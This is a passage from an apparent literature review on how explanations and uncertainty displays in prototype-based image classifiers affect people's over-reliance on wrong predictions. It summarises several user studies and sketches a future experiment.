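| Species, confidence and concepts (TCAV) | 45.3 |
| Species, confidence and similar examples (Gradient Similarity) | 63.0 |
| Species, confidence and similar examples (Representer Points) | 69.1 |

In a study by Chiaburu and colleagues, agreement with wrong predictions was 11 to 17 points higher in the groups that saw examples than with confidence alone, but 5 to 7 points lower in the groups that saw concepts. Their figures therefore support their warning that explanations made people copy wrong predictions more often only for examples. This is a concern for prototype networks, which also justify a prediction by showing similar examples. All the examples in the study supported the network's answer.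 Three similar bees with the same label may look like strong evidence, even if equally similar bees of another species exist.

Showing the nearest prototypes of a rival class might correct this imbalance, but the study did not test this. Softmax confidence alone did not reduce copying. The differences between groups are uncertain because the experiment used a pool of only 45 images, and the network misclassified only some of them.

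People identified bee species more accurately with the network's help, but explanations added no noticeable benefit over the predicted species alone. Their answers also became more uniform, even on images where the network was uncertain. When they worked alone again, they were no more accurate than at the start, so there was no sign they had learned to recognise the bees.

The best evidence for showing uncertainty comes from *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025), which studied models that answer questions about images and explain their answers in words. Participants saw the question, the answer and the explanation but not the image, and judged whether the answer was right. Some also saw a score for the explanation's quality.

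The score was the product of two measures, each between 0 and 1. Visual fidelity is the share of details in the explanation that another model can confirm in the image. Contrastiveness measures how well the explanation rules out other answers. In one example, a model wrongly answers that a photograph shows noon. Its explanation mentions a clock but not the time on it, and gets 0.50 for fidelity and 0.57 for contrastiveness, for a combined score of 0.29.

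On one of the two collections of questions, showing the combined score raised participants' accuracy by 11.1 percentage points. Over-reliance, which here means believing a wrong answer, fell by 15.4 points. Participants also rejected right answers less often, by 5.3 points, so the score didn't make them suspicious of everything. Real scores led to better judgements than the random scores shown to some participants as a control. Each version of the display had 30 participants and 300 judgements per collection, and the accuracy figures exclude "unsure" answers.

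He and colleagues also tested whether the score's label mattered. They labelled the same numbers as visual fidelity, contrastiveness or general confidence in the explanation, and the results were nearly identical. People apparently responded to how high the number was and paid little attention to what it measured, so a poorly chosen number could mislead them. If a prototype network displayed a similarity score of 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1, users might read it as a 90 per cent chance of being right, even if the software labelled it carefully. They might also take a high value of Prob-PSENN's distance quantile as a sign of confidence, when it means more doubt.

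Better calibrated scores led to better decisions. In a study that showed users several scores under the same name, calibration error explained about 60 per cent of the variation in users' accuracy. The study compared only four kinds of score, so the percentage is rough. Prototype matches usually lack the labels that calibration requires.

Listing which details were confirmed and which were not worked at least as well as showing the fidelity score. Listing the alternative answers that the explanation had failed to rule out worked less well than showing the contrastiveness score. A prototype network could also list confirmed and unconfirmed details, for example by reporting that it found the head but not the wing. However, its users can normally see the image, so an extra score may help them less than it helped people who could not see it.

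*Show or Suppress?* (Wang, Zhang and Lim, 2021) found less benefit. Participants accepted or rejected wines using a program that predicted a quality score from five chemical measurements. A bar chart showed how many points each measurement added to or subtracted from the score. One version of the chart also showed the uncertainty in each contribution caused by measurement errors.

Another version, called suppressing, reduced the contributions of uncertain measurements and gave more weight to reliable ones. In one example, an uncertain alcohol reading contributed 1.3 points instead of 2.5. The software told users about the change and let them switch back to the original chart. A further version combined both approaches.

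The analysis covered 131 people, who each used two versions, with 15 wines per version. Showing uncertainty increased the average decision time from 15.3 to 18.3 seconds and did not significantly improve decisions, confidence or trust compared with the ordinary chart. Suppressing it increased the average number of correct decisions from 12.6 to 13.9 out of 15 and also increased trust. The program's predictions were good throughout, so the experiment could not test whether greater trust would make people overlook errors.

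Before this experiment, the researchers interviewed 12 other people as they used the charts. Many said the uncertainty of each contribution helped them understand the program, but some misused it. One person thought the separate uncertainties were additional to the uncertainty of the total score, although they were parts of it. Another saw that a low reading for vinegar taint contributed −0.1 points, with an uncertainty of 1.0. She believed the contribution should be positive, so she used the uncertainty to justify raising her estimate by a full point.

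Suppressing unstable scores would be harder in a prototype network, because the network calculates its decision from the scores it displays. If the software lowered an unstable wing match from 4.4 to 2.0 only on the screen, the explanation would no longer reflect the decision. The network would have to use the lower score in its calculation too, which could change its accuracy.

### More information or less?

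The studies seem to disagree partly because their displays differed in how they affected the effort needed to check an answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh this effort against the benefit of getting the answer right. They tested this in five studies with 731 participants, who solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. Explanations did not reduce over-reliance in easy mazes, but they did in harder ones, because checking the explanation then took much less effort than solving the maze. Over-reliance also fell when explanations were easier to understand or when correct answers paid more.

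The best display seems to depend on the task. Anyone can look at a doubtful digit in a second, so two overlapping density curves would take longer to interpret than the digit itself, and the label set "4 or 9" may be enough. In an ultrasound video, finding the doubtful area can take much longer. A marker on a hidden valve leaflet could save the doctor that search, but a general warning that the explanation is uncertain would not.

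The argument for showing users more information is strongest when they cannot easily see it themselves. The scores in He and colleagues' study meet this condition, because participants had no access to the image. A prototype network can provide similar information by showing that a rival class has equally close prototypes or that an X-ray lies far from all the training data. Without this information, users see only evidence for the predicted class, as did the people who copied wrong bee identifications.

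Extra information also takes time to use. If a display adds 3 seconds to each decision, as in the wine experiment, a person who makes 200 decisions a day spends 10 more minutes on them. Clinicians may also lose trust for the wrong reasons. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* cites a systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues, which found that explanations can increase clinicians' trust, leave it unchanged or reduce it. Explanations can reduce trust when they are confusing, mentally demanding or unsuited to the task.

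Numerical scores can also suggest false precision. A score of 6.499 looks like a careful measurement, but users cannot tell whether 6.4 would be meaningfully worse. Adding an error range makes the score less misleading only if the range covers the relevant sources of doubt. A range from repeated runs with dropout, for example, would not cover the possibility that the network matched a scanner's pattern instead of a tumour.

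Showing uncertainty can also lead people to reject right predictions. Suppose a network is right about 900 of 1,000 photographs, and its users accept predictions at the rates HIVE found for ProtoPNet. They would accept about 54 wrong predictions and reject about 241 right ones. If a warning lowered both acceptance rates by 10 percentage points, users would accept 10 fewer wrong predictions but reject 90 more right ones. A display has to help people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and a study that reports only over-reliance cannot show whether it does.

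On this evidence, it is hard to justify showing every uncertainty measure by default. A sensible starting point is to show the main rival class and the place to check only when there is real doubt, and to keep curves and numerical details for users who ask for them. A number should appear prominently only if tests on labelled cases have shown that it separates right predictions from wrong ones. This recommendation combines results from quite different tasks, so it would need testing with a prototype network.

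### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies gave people the same prototype explanations with and without an explicit measure of uncertainty, so there is no direct evidence here that showing uncertainty helps users of prototype networks. Vadillo and colleagues illustrate their displays with examples and measure the model's accuracy, but neither shows whether people would make better decisions with the curves or counterarguments.

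A suitable experiment could use the same network and images for everyone. One group would see only the prototype matches, another would also see their uncertainty, and a third would see random uncertainty values in the same format. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether people benefit from the information or just become more careful when they see a warning. The images should include plenty of wrong predictions, and the researchers should report how many wrong predictions people accept, how many right ones they reject and how long they take.

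Such an experiment would need more people than most of those described above. In HIVE, the share of ProtoPNet's wrong predictions that each participant recognised had a standard deviation of 36 percentage points across participants. With the same spread, a new study would need about 200 people per group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10-point improvement. With 50 people per group, as in HIVE, the improvement would have to be about 20 points for the study to have the same chance of detecting it.

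The experiment could also test whether people understand where a match lies. *DisParQ* (2026) uses a suitable task in a study with 120 participants. Participants see pictures that illustrate one prototype and a new image with four marked regions, then choose either the region where the model locates the prototype or "none of the above". Researchers could run this task with and without a display of how much the location varies, and check whether people choose "none of the above" more often when the match is unreliable.
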